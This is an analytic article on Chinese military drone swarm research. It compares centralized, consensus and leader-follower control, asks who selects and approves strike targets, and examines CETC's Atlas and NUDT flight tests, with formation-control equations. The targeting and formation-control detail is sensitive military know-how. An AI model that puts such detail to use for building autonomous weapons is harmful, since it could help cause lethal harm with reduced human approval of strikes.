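# Centralized, distributed and leader-follower control in Chinese drone swarm research

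## What swarm control architectures are and what targeting authority means

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that share a task and exchange data in flight to adjust to one another's behavior. The several hundred drones in a typical light show are not a swarm, because each follows a path that a computer on the ground calculated beforehand. If one drops out, the rest continue on their paths and leave a hole in the picture. In a swarm, the neighboring drones would detect the loss and could close the gap.

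Chinese researchers have published on the military use of swarms since at least 2013, when Niu Yifeng and two co-authors described an operating concept in the journal *National Defense Science and Technology*. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defense electronics company, conducted the first flights to draw wide notice, flying 67 small fixed-wing drones together in November 2016 and 119 in June 2017. In 2017, the analyst Elsa Kania wrote in China Brief's *Swarms at War* that the Chinese tests seemed deliberately to follow American ones with larger numbers. However, an observer can infer very little from a formation's size about which drone in it makes the decisions.

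Definitions of "swarm" differ on how much control a person or lead drone can have. CETC's definition, reported by Liang (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, is based on aircraft that can each control themselves and centers on "collaborative node interaction." *Interference management for UAV swarms* (2025), a Chinese review of radio interference, allows for both autonomous and semi-autonomous operation, so a person could still give orders. An article on the American military-affairs site War on the Rocks uses a much narrower definition. Under that definition, one person flying many drones and a formation that follows a leader do not count as swarming, because neither group can reorganize itself when the situation changes and both have a single point of failure. This would exclude much of the Chinese work described as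 swarm research.

The dispute is about control architecture, that is, which node computes decisions, which nodes carry them out and which nodes exchange data with each other. A node is any member of the system that can send or receive data or make decisions, such as a ground station, a crewed aircraft or a single small drone.

### Four models of coordination

The English labels analysts most often use for these arrangements come from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His longer report, *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (Scharre, 2014), urged the American military to exploit swarms before others did. A few months later, *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) set out four models, from most to least centralized. The models differ in how they would handle a simple case, in which drone 2 spots a truck and one aircraft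 should go and take a closer look.

In centralized control, drone 2 sends the truck's position to a central planner, perhaps a computer in the ground station. The planner already has the position and fuel state of every aircraft. The planner picks drone 4 and sends it the coordinates, so drone 4 doesn't need to communicate directly with drone 2.

Hierarchical control adds a layer between the higher controller and the individual drones. Drone 2 reports a truck to drone 1, which directs a squad of four. Drone 1 sends drone 4 and passes the higher controller a short message that there is one truck and one aircraft is on its way. The higher controller can overrule that choice, but it does not have to calculate which drone to send.

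In coordination by consensus, no single drone or controller collects all the information. Drone 2 broadcasts the truck's position to the aircraft in radio range, and each calculates how long it would need to get there. Drone 3 bids 70 seconds, drone 4 bids 40, and drone 5 bids 95. Every drone keeps the lowest bid it has received so far and repeats it to its neighbors. After a few rounds they all hold the same entry, "drone 4, 40 seconds", and drone 4 goes to the truck. This method is an auction without an auctioneer. Scharre's category of coordination by consensus also includes voting.

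In emergent coordination, drone 2 turns toward the truck without transmitting anything. Drone 3 is programmed to stay near any aircraft it can see, so it turns too, and drone 4 turns because drone 3 did. Scharre compares this to flocks and herds, and also describes a second method, used by termites, in which one animal changes its surroundings and others react to the change.

A central planner can reach a good solution quickly, but it needs enough bandwidth to collect all the data and send out all the orders, and a detailed plan can become outdated in a fast-moving battle. Consensus needs less bandwidth but takes several rounds of messages. An emergent swarm has no messages to jam, and an enemy cannot seize it by capturing one controller, though its commander may also find it hard to predict. Scharre thought that the best swarm would use bandwidth when it was available and fall back on decentralized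 decisions when it was not, and that different models could serve different kinds of decision within one mission.

These labels come from Scharre, an American analyst, and Chinese engineers did not build their designs to fit them. The literature they work from uses its own categories. *Miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a Chinese review of the field, cites papers on virtual leaders, virtual structures, flocking and auctions, many of them by American and European authors. Control engineers also use "consensus" more narrowly than Scharre does, for a method in which each drone repeatedly adjusts a value, such as its heading, toward the values of its neighbors until all agree. Leader-follower control, one of the most common ways to keep drones in formation, has no category of its own among Scharre's four. The leader in this method is only the aircraft whose position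 and speed the others use to steer, and it may have no authority over what they attack.

### Four powers over a target

Targeting authority is separate from coordination. It consists of the powers to select a target, assign it to an aircraft, approve the strike and call it off.

In a hypothetical swarm of five drones, drones 1 and 2 carry cameras, drones 3 and 4 carry warheads, and drone 5 relays radio traffic to a ground station behind a ridge. A crewed aircraft circles farther away. Drone 1's camera picks up two vehicles, and its software classifies one as a radar truck and enters it as a target. Drones 3 and 4 compare flight times, and drone 3 takes the job because it can reach the truck in four minutes, while drone 4 would need six. An officer in the ground station studies the image relayed by drone 5 and approves the attack. Two minutes later, the aircraft's crew sees a bus pull up beside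 the truck and orders drone 3 to break off. In this example, one drone has the authority to select the target, two drones to assign the attack, the ground station to approve it, and the crewed aircraft to call it off.

This swarm is decentralized in assignment, which drones 3 and 4 settled between themselves by Scharre's consensus model, but not in approval, since neither could attack without the officer. Scharre allowed for this kind of split when he suggested that human controllers might divide the work by function, with one person monitoring the health of the vehicles, another setting goals and a third approving high-risk actions such as the use of force.

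In a second version of the swarm, the officer gives approval before takeoff to attack any radar truck in the valley until noon. This is pre-delegated authority, permission that remains valid without further contact. The drones, the radios, the data links and the bidding between drones 3 and 4 are all unchanged. But if an enemy shoots down drone 5 early in the mission, the first version can no longer get permission from the ground station and does not strike, while the second still strikes and the officer cannot withdraw the permission.

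Selection and assignment are the easiest pair to confuse, because engineers often describe assignment in language that seems to cover both. An assignment algorithm takes a list of targets and a list of aircraft and matches them to save time or fuel, or to raise the expected damage. Selection happens earlier, when a person or a system decides which targets go on the list. A paper can cover assignment in detail without addressing who or what selects the targets, or who gives permission to attack them.

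Chinese military writers have their own terms for the human's role. With a human *in* the loop, a person controls the drone. With a human *on* the loop, the drone acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human *outside* the loop, the person only sets the intention. In the valley, an operator who steers drone 3 onto the truck is in the loop. An operator who watches it fly there, ready to press the abort key, is on the loop. An operator who orders that no radar in the valley be working by noon, and leaves the swarm to carry out the order, is outside the loop.

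In Western debates about autonomous weapons, "human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve each attack. The Chinese categories instead describe how closely a person controls the machine, so they do not fully determine who holds the four powers. An operator "on the loop" could supervise a swarm's flight and still hold a veto over every strike. Another operator with the same screen and title could be supervising a swarm whose strikes a commander had approved in advance.

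### Who publishes, and what the publications can prove

Five institutions matter most for the published designs. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Beihang University in Beijing, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics are civilian universities with long ties to the defense industry. CETC builds and demonstrates systems. Other institutions also work on swarming. A list that Kania compiled in 2017 from patents on swarming also included Tsinghua University, two universities in Harbin and a drone institute of the missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation. NUDT was not on the list, which she warned was probably incomplete.

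Chinese researchers' journal papers are the best evidence of how a method works. A control paper normally gives the equations, the assumptions about which drones can receive signals from which others, and the results of a simulation or, less often, a flight. Wang and colleagues, for instance, could cite their own 2019 flight experiments. A paper cannot establish that any military unit uses the method.

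Patents are better evidence of intent than of performance, because an applicant need not have built the invention. A patent has to describe the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it and state what is new, so it often specifies each node's role more clearly than a paper would. China keeps its national defense patents secret, so the published patents are an incomplete set.

On September 29, 2025, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society, issued a set of standards for uncrewed systems that sense, decide and act together. CICC's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025) sets out the overall architecture and begins its general requirements with autonomy, while a companion CICC volume defines the terms. A third, CICC's *无人系统协同感知、决策与控制 态势感知* (2025), covers situational awareness. Nanjing University of Aeronautics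 and Astronautics, Northwestern Polytechnical University and several other universities and companies, including the drone helicopter maker Zhuhai Ziyan, supplied its drafters. The standards therefore show what a group of institutions that design these systems could agree on, but they are voluntary, and the PLA has its own series of military standards.

Testing is less settled than architecture. In 2025, He, Shu and colleagues at a Chinese institute for aviation standards were still sorting swarms into types, working out which capabilities to measure and proposing which test standards China should write first (*Research on the Comprehensive Test Standard for UAV Swarm*). Without common tests, even a Chinese buyer would find it hard to compare one institution's "autonomous swarm" with another's.

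Essays by officers, many of them in the military newspaper PLA Daily, are evidence of what the armed forces are debating. An officer who writes that commanders should keep the final decision on a strike is stating an opinion, which may become a rule or may be a complaint that no such rule exists.

State television is the weakest source on how swarms are controlled, and the most widely repeated. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a test by NUDT and said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) repeated the claim for Indian readers. According to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, the South China Morning Post and the Indian broadcaster NDTV first reported it abroad. DroneXL described the footage as a demonstration of "mass coordination". All of these reports go back to one broadcast, and the figure of 200 drones to one operator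 is consistent with almost any architecture. A central computer could have sent each aircraft its orders after the soldier pressed a button, or the aircraft could have divided the work among themselves.

Images of swarms also need careful interpretation. Media coverage of CETC's 67-drone flight in 2016 included a sequence in which the swarm hunts down a missile launcher and dives onto it, but Kania pointed out that the sequence was computer animation. In the article that Liang reported in September 2026, CETC's own Intelligent Technology Research Institute wrote that "hundreds of drones flying together" may look impressive without being effective in combat, and listed planning and decision-making among the capabilities to assess.

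### What researchers work on and what the PLA has

A patent on a swarm without a central controller does not show that the PLA flies one, mainly because a patent applicant has to offer something new. Patents therefore tend to cover problems that engineers are still solving rather than methods that already work. A ground station that gathers data from a dozen drones and sends each one a route is an old idea with little left to patent, but a protocol that lets the same drones divide up targets while half their radio links are failing can still be patented.

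Funding also gave researchers good reason to work on swarms without a central controller. In August 2016, the equipment department of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, issued research guidelines offering funds for "bee swarm" drones. Kania lists the topics as self-organizing networks, swarm networking and positioning, and resistance to jamming. Patents from researchers who wanted those funds are good evidence that the PLA sought these capabilities, but rather weak evidence that it had them.

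A single patent usually covers one function, such as keeping formation or dividing up search areas. An analyst can correctly classify it under consensus, but the drones that use it may still get their targets and their permission to strike from one ground station. The five drones in the valley, for example, got their permission that way. A patent on coordination therefore does not prove that a swarm chooses its own targets.

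Reports of actual tests do not establish what the PLA has either. *China Readies Drone Swarms for Future War* (2025), from the American research organization CNA, describes two tests by CETC. In 2020 the company tested a vehicle that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones at a time, together with drones dropped from a helicopter, and in May 2021 it announced a launcher for up to 200. A senior colonel of the PLA Air Force called the second test a very important step toward a "true swarm", which implies that the PLA did not yet have one, although CETC had been advertising "centerless" networks among its drones since 2016. A launcher can put 200 drones in the air, but it does not determine how they will coordinate once they are there. CNA's longer report, *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), which draws on Chinese writings from 2019 through 2024, also concluded that China had largely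 lagged behind the leading military powers in autonomous and semi-autonomous swarms and meant to speed up their development.

CETC has made new claims since CNA's assessment, which is more than a year old. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports that the company now says one person can control 96 drones, and that engineers said on state television that the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal". If that means the drones redistribute tasks among themselves after losing contact with their operator, at least one Chinese system has moved well past centralized control. But the phrase could also describe drones that follow a stored plan, as light-show drones do.

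DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that in November 2026, writers in PLA Daily complained that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command. They held up as a model Delta, the Ukrainian software that shares a live picture of the battlefield with front-line units. American analysts doubted that the Communist Party would let its officers decide for themselves. If the analysts are right, Chinese drones may well be able to divide targets among themselves some years before junior officers are allowed to approve an attack on a target.

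## Swarms directed from a ground station

Centralized control, with one planner on the ground, grew out of systems for flying a single drone, as Chen, Tang and Lao explain in *Communication Architectures* (2020). Each aircraft takes its commands directly from the station over its own radio link.

### The decision cycle

Suppose ten drones are searching a valley for vehicles. Several times a second, each one sends the ground station its position, speed, heading and remaining battery, along with images or detections from its camera. Every report carries a time stamp because it can arrive late, after the drone has moved.

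The station merges these reports into one picture. If drone 3 reports a truck and drone 7 reports a truck 40 meters away, the software has to work out whether there are two trucks or one seen from different sides. If it gets this wrong, the station will either send two drones after one truck or leave a second truck alone because the software merged it with the first.

Next, the station needs a target list. A person can mark vehicles on a screen, or software can add them. The station then estimates the flight time, fuel use or risk for each possible pairing of drone and target, and looks for the set of pairings with the lowest total. It plots a route for each drone, checks that no two drones would be in the same place at the same time, and sends each drone its waypoints and target coordinates.

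The drone's autopilot keeps it level and follows the waypoints. Meanwhile, the station receives new reports and repeats the calculation. If drone 7 crashes, its reports stop, and in the next round the planner gives its target to another drone. The surviving drones don't have to detect the loss.

### Paths loaded in advance

The older scheme behind light shows also uses a ground station and can look the same to an observer. The station loads each drone with its own path, a list of positions and times, and the drones exchange no data in flight. They avoid collisions only because the planner spaced the paths far enough apart. Much civilian drone flying works this way too. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in the journal of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, write that most existing flight controllers work in isolation, so drones rely mainly on preplanned routes to avoid one another.

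Even if an operator can upload a new path during the flight, the scheme is a decision cycle only if data from the drones comes back and changes the plan.

With preloaded paths, someone selects the target and assigns it to a drone before takeoff, and neither decision can be changed afterward. TWZ's *Drone Swarm Launcher Truck Displayed At China’s Big Arms Expo* describes this limit for a Chinese launcher truck with a tall mast for radio contact. Without a live link, the truck's drones might still hit a stationary target or fly a reconnaissance route and return, but an operator could not give them new targets in flight.

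An observer could distinguish the decision cycle from preloaded paths by moving the target or removing a drone. Under the decision cycle, the station would redirect an aircraft in response. Drones on preloaded paths would hit the target's original position, and none would replace the missing drone. A test with stationary targets and no drone losses cannot distinguish the two schemes.

### Why one planner can find the best assignment

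The main advantage of a central planner is that it can compare every possible pairing of drones and targets at once. In the following example, three drones have to attack three targets, and the numbers are flight times in minutes.

| | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Drone 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Drone 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Target A is the nearest to all three drones. If each drone flew to its nearest target, they would all attack A and leave B and C untouched.

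A slightly better rule lets the drones choose in turn, each taking the nearest target that is still free. Drone 1 takes A (2 minutes), drone 2 takes B (8 minutes) because A is gone, and drone 3 takes C (7 minutes), for a total of 17 minutes. But there are only six ways to pair three drones with three targets, and a planner with the whole table can check them all. The best pairing sends drone 1 to B, drone 2 to A and drone 3 to C, which takes 3 + 3 + 7 = 13 minutes. Drone 1 flies one minute longer than it would to A, but drone 2 flies five minutes less than it would to B.

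The reason for that trade is in drone 2's row of the table, where the second choice is much worse than the first, so drone 1's own row doesn't show it. If c(i, j) is the time drone i needs to reach target j, the planner looks for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total c(i, j), and it needs every row to be sure of finding it. Drones that bid against one another can come close to that pairing or even reach it, but they have to exchange messages to make up for the rows they lack.

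Which plan is best depends on the chosen measure. The 13-minute plan hits target A after three minutes, and the 17-minute plan hits it after two. If A is a radar that is about to guide missiles, a commander may well prefer the second plan. Engineers can build that preference into the table by giving A a greater weight, so whoever sets the weights indirectly influences the assignment.

### Computing load, delay and radio traffic

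Ten drones can be paired with ten targets in about 3.6 million ways, and 96 drones with 96 targets in roughly 10 to the power of 150 ways. For the simple problem in the table, standard algorithms find the best pairing without checking every one, in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of drones. For 96 drones this is on the order of a million steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

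Real missions are harder because the pairings affect one another. A jamming drone may have to arrive before the attacking drone, or a target may need two hits within ten seconds. A route that is safe for one aircraft may stop being safe after another has alerted the defenders. The planner can't solve such a problem from a fixed table, and searching for a guaranteed best answer can become too slow to be useful.

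Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Review on UAV swarm task allocation technology*, compare the methods Chinese and foreign researchers have used to allocate tasks from a control center. Exact methods, such as exhaustive search and branch and bound, place a heavy load on the control center and work poorly in random or changing conditions. Heuristic methods are faster but don't guarantee the best plan. A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps a set of candidate plans and repeatedly combines the better ones. Bi and colleagues say these methods are easy to implement and perform well, but the resulting plans have a random element, and the swarm still depends on one fixed control center.

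They divide distributed methods into two groups, which roughly match Scharre's consensus and emergent models. In the first, the drones negotiate with one another, which scales well but places high demands on communications. In the second, the drones react in simple ways to their surroundings, which takes little computing, tolerates failures and works about equally well for small and large swarms.

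Bi and colleagues count communications as a weakness of negotiation but not of central planning, which is a little surprising. Scharre took the opposite view. Both can be right, because which method needs more communication depends on what the drones transmit. Bids are tiny, while a report to a central planner may include video.

If each drone sends a 100-byte status message ten times a second (8 kilobits per second) and one compressed video stream of 1 megabit per second, ten drones need about 10 megabits per second, 48 need about 48, and 96 need about 97. This rough estimate ignores retransmissions and the extra data that radio protocols add. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of drones, and almost all of it is video. The status messages of all 96 drones together take up less capacity than one drone's video stream.

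Engineers have a strong reason to put recognition software on the drones, because a drone that sends one small still image when it finds a vehicle needs only a fraction of the transmission capacity of a drone that streams everything. But the software then determines which images reach the ground station.

Delay is the other drawback. Most of it comes from drones waiting their turn on a shared channel, from the calculation and from the operator. Chen and colleagues attribute the delay to distance, since messages between drones have to travel through the station, which is usually much farther away than the other drone. But a radio signal covers 50 kilometers in less than a fifth of a millisecond, so the travel time only becomes noticeable if the link runs through a high-orbiting satellite. At 150 kilometers per hour, a drone flies about 83 meters in a two-second cycle, and a truck it is chasing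 may turn off the road in that time.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the centralized arrangement suits small swarms with fairly simple missions, but they call it unreliable because losing the station paralyzes the whole network. In *Key Technologies for Loitering Munition Swarm Systems*, a Chinese review of drones that circle before diving onto a target, Zou, Chang and colleagues (2026) write that such swarms will face weak computing power and weak connectivity in combat. Weak onboard computers are a reason to do the planning on the ground, but drones with weak radio links can't depend on the ground for their plans.

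### CETC's test in 2020

In September 2020, the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, a CETC subsidiary, tested the 48-drone launch vehicle with small attack drones. CETC's video shows up to 11 of them flying in formation while a person directs their movements on a touch screen, according to TWZ's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box*. The drones relayed their images to the operator, and the footage included a simulated attack on a mock target (Janes, 2020).

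According to Defaiya's *China Tests ‘Barrage Swarm’ Launcher of 48 Attack Drones* (2020), an operator on the ground chose the target by tapping it in a drone's video feed on a tablet. The drones then homed in on it.

It is less clear whether the ground station or the drones assigned the targets. Defaiya also reported that the swarm's software would spread the drones over all the targets instead of sending every drone to the most valuable vehicle. It linked the system to a chip that CETC had announced a year earlier, which the company claimed handled flight control and mission planning. Such a chip could let the drones assign targets themselves, but this does not show that CETC used it that way in the test.

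This test was not a flight of 200 drones, though *Ordnance Industry Science Technology*, a defense magazine in Xi'an whose report Army Recognition relayed, wrote that the system could launch as many as 200 at once. The South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters* dates CETC's flight of 200 drones to November 2017, and Yicai Global later reported that flight as a national record for fixed-wing drones. The soldier with more than 200 drones whom Rediff described in 2026 belongs to a separate test by NUDT.

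A military insider told the South China Morning Post in 2020 that the technology was still at an early stage. The main worry was that an enemy could jam the communications, and the military had also found the artificial intelligence too slow to react. Both problems would be particularly serious for a system that depends on a tablet and a radio link.

### The Atlas system

CETC's newer system, Atlas, has separate vehicles for command, support and launch. The launch vehicle, Swarm-2, carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds, so launching them all takes about two minutes and 20 seconds. CCTV broadcast what it called the first full-process demonstration on March 25, 2026. According to *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), CCTV's English script for the footage, one operator can control up to 96 drones, the load of two launch vehicles.

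For the test, the team set up three targets that looked alike, one representing a command vehicle. According to the Chinese report from CCTV's military channel, the system completed its reconnaissance, identified the command vehicle "autonomously", opened the launcher and fired the drones, which locked onto the target while in flight and hit it. The report uses the same Chinese word, *zhikongche*, for the target and for Atlas's own command vehicle. CETC thus demonstrated the system by destroying the kind of vehicle that a centralized swarm depends on.

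CCTV never lists the command vehicle's functions, so the evidence for what it decides is indirect. Its name means a vehicle for command and control. The Chinese report says a single technician controls the 96 drones and compares this to one person holding nearly a hundred kites on one string. EurAsian Times (2026), relying on the Global Times, gives the same limit of 96 for the command vehicle. The crew can also set the type and order of the drones it launches, sending reconnaissance drones first or jamming drones ahead of the attackers. This decision is almost certainly made on the ground, since the drones are still in their tubes when it takes effect.

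The order of events also suggests that the drones were directed from the ground. If the system identified the target before the launcher opened, something other than the attacking drones found it and passed the information on. A computer on the ground could then have chosen a drone for the attack before any attacker was in the air. However, this inference is only reliable if the television script gives the events in their true order. We Are The Mighty, an American military site, says reconnaissance drones launched first and found the target. This is plausible, and CCTV says Atlas can launch its drones in that order, but it does not say in either of its accounts that Atlas did so in this test.

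According to the Chinese report, an algorithm gives each drone a "smart brain", but the abilities it describes are modest. The drones exchange information, adjust their positions relative to one another and avoid collisions when air currents disturb them. The section's heading mentions drones filling gaps in real time, which suggests that one could replace a lost drone, but the text only describes keeping formation. None of this involves choosing targets or dividing them up. The attacking drone also locked onto its target, meaning it kept the target in view and steered toward it. A drone can do this whether a person, the station or its own software chose the target.

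The footage does not establish whether the recognition software ran on a drone or in the swarm's own command vehicle. The engineer Zhang Wei told CCTV that "our drone swarm" had identified the target command vehicle, while the script attributes the identification to the whole system. The phrase "autonomously identified" fits both possibilities. The test also reveals almost nothing about how the system assigns drones to targets, because Zhang described only one drone closing in on one target. Dividing 96 drones among 40 targets, some of them moving, would test this, but CCTV did not show such a test. It is also unclear whether a person approved the strike.

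CETC's later description of Chinese technology in general makes Atlas look less centralized, although it was not specifically about Atlas. In the article that Liang reported in September 2026, the company's Intelligent Technology Research Institute wrote that China had "fully mastered" path planning and dynamic task allocation for large fixed-wing swarms. The institute also described networks without a center that recover by themselves from losses and jamming.

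A decentralized network can still carry orders from a single planner. Chen and colleagues describe swarms in which the drones pass data to one another and a single "gateway" drone handles contact with the ground, including instructions from the station. If an enemy shoots down a relay drone, the others can reroute the data, but the orders still come from the station. The term "dynamic task allocation" does not establish whether control is centralized either, because a station that recalculates assignments every two seconds is also allocating tasks dynamically.

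Atlas probably divides control between the drones and the command vehicle. CCTV describes the drones keeping their own formation. The vehicle appears to hold the target list and assign the drones, judging from its name, the single operator and the order of events. However, the Foreign Policy Research Institute reported the engineers' claim that the drones can finish a mission without any signal. If this means that the drones reassign targets among themselves, the inference about the vehicle is wrong.

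### When the drones propose the targets

In a fully centralized swarm, the ground station both selects targets and assigns drones to them. The station still handles assignment when the drones carry recognition software. A drone that has found a truck lacks the other drones' positions and fuel levels, so the station has to make the comparison in the cost table. Selection may not stay with the station, depending on what it does with a target that a drone proposes.

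In the 2020 test, the operator looked at the video and tapped the target. If a drone instead sent a cropped image labeled "radar truck, 87 percent" for an officer to accept or reject, the officer would still select the target, but only from the vehicles the software had reported. If the software mistook a radar truck for a bus, the officer wouldn't see the truck and couldn't select it, unless the station also received the video.

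The station could also automatically add every proposal above 80 percent to the list. The software on the drones and whoever set the threshold, perhaps days before the mission, would then determine what went on the list, although it would still be in the command vehicle and a diagram of the system would look the same.

Having many drones per operator makes the automatic version tempting. If each of 96 drones proposes one target every ten minutes, a single operator receives a proposal about every six seconds. If four drones typically report each vehicle, merging duplicates would give the operator about 25 seconds per vehicle. That is enough time to look at a picture, but hardly enough to request another from a different angle. A claim that one person can control 96 drones is therefore a reason to doubt that the person examines every target.

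CCTV's footage of Atlas shows an operator at work and a screen with the designated target on it. The footage does not show whether the operator marked the target or found it already marked.

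## Leader-follower formations

In a leader-follower formation, only the leader needs a planned route, whereas a central planner plots one for every drone. Each follower steers by the leader's position. *A Multi-UAV Formation Obstacle Avoidance Method Combined Improved Simulated Annealing* (2025) uses the simplest version, in which one leader flies to a fixed destination and four followers each keep a constant offset from it, forming a triangle. The leader only has to transmit its position and how it is moving, so it sets the group's course without giving orders.

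### How a follower holds its place

The leader transmits its position, heading and speed several times a second. The follower adds its own offset, for example 30 meters behind the leader and 30 meters to the right, to calculate its slot, the point where it should be. It then compares the slot with its own position from satellite navigation and separates the gap into two distances. It corrects the distance along the direction of flight by changing speed and the distance to the side by turning slightly.

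Suppose the leader is flying due north at 18 meters per second and is 500 meters east and 1,000 meters north of a reference point on the ground. The follower's slot is then 530 meters east and 970 meters north of that point. The follower is at 534 meters east and 950 meters north, so it is 20 meters behind its slot and 4 meters too far to the right.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated flight control of miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms*, give a speed rule that NUDT tested in flight. For a follower flying parallel to its leader, it simplifies to

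v = v_L + k₁d + k₂(v_L − v_F)

where v is the speed the follower should fly, v_L is the leader's speed, v_F is the follower's present speed and d is how far the follower is behind its slot (negative if it is ahead). The designers choose the constants k₁ and k₂. With k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.5 and a follower flying at 17 meters per second, the rule gives 18 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 20.5 meters per second, so the follower speeds up.

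A little later, the follower is 10 meters behind and flying at 20 meters per second. The rule now gives 18 + 1 − 1 = 18, so the follower starts to slow down before it reaches the slot. Without the last term, the rule would give 19, and the follower would be more likely to overshoot.

The follower needs the leader's heading because its slot moves around the leader when the leader turns. When the leader is flying north, "30 meters behind and 30 meters to the right" means 30 meters south and 30 meters east of it. After the leader turns right to fly east, the same slot is 30 meters west and 30 meters south of it. Wang and colleagues also feed the leader's rate of turn into the follower's heading command, so the follower begins to turn with the leader instead of waiting until it is out of position.

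Fixed-wing drones are harder to keep in formation than quadcopters because they can't stop or fly backward. NUDT's drones stall at about 8 meters per second and reach at most 25. With the constants above, a follower that matches the leader's speed but is 100 meters ahead of its slot would be commanded to fly at 8 meters per second and might stall. If it were 100 meters behind, the command would be 28 meters per second, which it can't reach.

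One solution is a correction that levels off as the error grows. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *UAV formation pathtracking method based on vector field*, keep each follower's commanded speed within a fixed margin of the leader's, however far the follower is out of position. The researchers, from Northwestern Polytechnical University and a flight-control institute in Xi'an, tested the method on simulated aircraft, with real data cables in place of radio links. The leader had six waypoints, while the three followers had only instructions to stay 100 meters west, north and south of it. In shifting wind, the formation settled faster and with smaller errors than under a standard waypoint method.

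Wang and colleagues dealt with large errors by giving the follower two kinds of route. A follower far from its slot flies straight toward it. Once it is close, it flies parallel to the leader's track and gradually moves sideways into place. It changes to the parallel route at a shorter distance from the slot than it changes back, so a follower near the boundary doesn't keep switching between the two.

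The follower does not have to do its own calculations, so a formation can have a leader in the air and still depend on a computer on the ground. *Formation Method and Flight Test of Multiple UAVs Based on Leader-Follower Pattern* describes an early Chinese test with two aircraft, in which a ground station exchanged data with both and uploaded control commands during the flight.

### Virtual leaders

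The leader can be a real aircraft or a virtual leader, which is a point that software moves along the planned path. The real drones keep their offsets from this point. Any drone that has the path and an accurate clock can calculate where the point is, so no drone has to transmit its position. For example, if the point starts at noon and moves at 18 meters per second, it will be 1,080 meters along the path at one minute past noon.

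An enemy can't shoot down a virtual leader, which makes it attractive to military designers. The formation also flies more steadily, because a virtual leader is a calculated point that wind can't move. If a gust pushes a real leader five meters sideways, every follower's slot moves five meters too. The designer can also put the virtual leader wherever is most convenient, such as the center of the formation.

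The disadvantage is that the drones must all have the same path. If the operator changes the route and two of ten drones miss the message, those two will follow a different point from the rest. A simple virtual leader also keeps moving when a drone falls behind, unless the drones report their positions and the software slows the point down. Du and colleagues describe a related method for single aircraft that adjusts the point's speed to the curvature of the path and to what the aircraft can do, but sharp bends remain difficult.

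Drones that follow a virtual leader can still have unequal roles. In *Cooperative Sensing Enhanced UAV Path-Following and Obstacle Avoidance with Variable Formation* (2025), five simulated drones followed a virtual leader with errors of less than 1.7 meters, but one of the five assigned the others the points they had to follow.

### NUDT's flights with 21 drones

The 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues is still the most detailed published account of a Chinese leader-follower swarm in flight. The journal received it in November 2018, so it is evidence of what NUDT could do about eight years ago, but it does not establish how the university controlled the more than 200 drones that CCTV showed in January 2026.

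The team built 21 identical drones with a wingspan of 1.8 meters and a cruising speed of about 18 meters per second, and divided them into three groups of two leaders and five followers. The drones took off one after another and circled at several altitudes, using a consensus method to line up, until they were ready to get into formation.

Each leader had its own path, which its software calculated by fitting a smooth curve through a list of waypoints. It steered to stay on this path. To stay level with one another, the leaders compared how far along their paths they were, and those behind sped up while those ahead slowed down. A leader that had strayed far from its path did not coordinate with the others until it was close to the path again.

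The followers needed no path information. They flew by the rule described above, steering by their leaders and coordinating within their group. This reduced radio traffic, since most of the swarm were followers. Wang and colleagues considered it infeasible to link every drone directly to the ground, because the drones' simultaneous transmissions would overwhelm the channel, so each drone exchanged data with at most eight of its nearest neighbors.

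A single commander operated the ground station, a converted vehicle. The commander plotted the swarm's trajectories during the flight, monitored the drones and sent high-level commands. The 21 drones needed only six paths, and ten more followers would not have required a seventh. This helps explain how one person can direct many drones without any of them being especially intelligent. A claim that one soldier controls 200 drones may therefore mean that the soldier directs a handful of leaders.

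In the 21-drone flight, the leaders stayed within 10 meters of their paths and within 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, of the right heading. The groups were supposed to fly 160 meters apart along the path, and their initially large spacing errors shrank toward zero. For the followers, Wang and colleagues reported the results of one group of five, whose distances from their slots gradually fell to small values. The 10-meter figure applies only to the leaders' path-following and doesn't measure how tightly the whole formation flew.

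The swarm also changed shape in flight, forming a triangle, a V, two rows, two columns and the characters *ba yi*, "eight one", which stand for August 1, the PLA's founding day, and appear on its emblem. To change shape, the leaders flew new coordinated paths. The followers usually received only the new pattern, with as many slots as there were followers, and an algorithm then assigned each follower a slot.

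This is an assignment problem like the one with three drones and three targets, except that followers are assigned to slots in a formation. Wang and colleagues minimized the longest move any one follower had to make relative to its leader, rather than the total of all the moves. Suppose follower 1 is already in slot P and 30 meters from slot Q, while follower 2 is 30 meters from P and 50 from Q. The total is smallest, at 50 meters, if follower 1 stays put and follower 2 moves to Q. If follower 1 moves to Q and follower 2 moves to P, the total rises to 60 meters, but neither moves more than 30, and the formation is probably complete sooner.

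The drones' onboard computers calculated the risk of a collision within 50 milliseconds. Avoidance maneuvers and changes of formation took at most 10 seconds. When the team put balloons and quadcopters in the swarm's way, the drones planned new paths around them.

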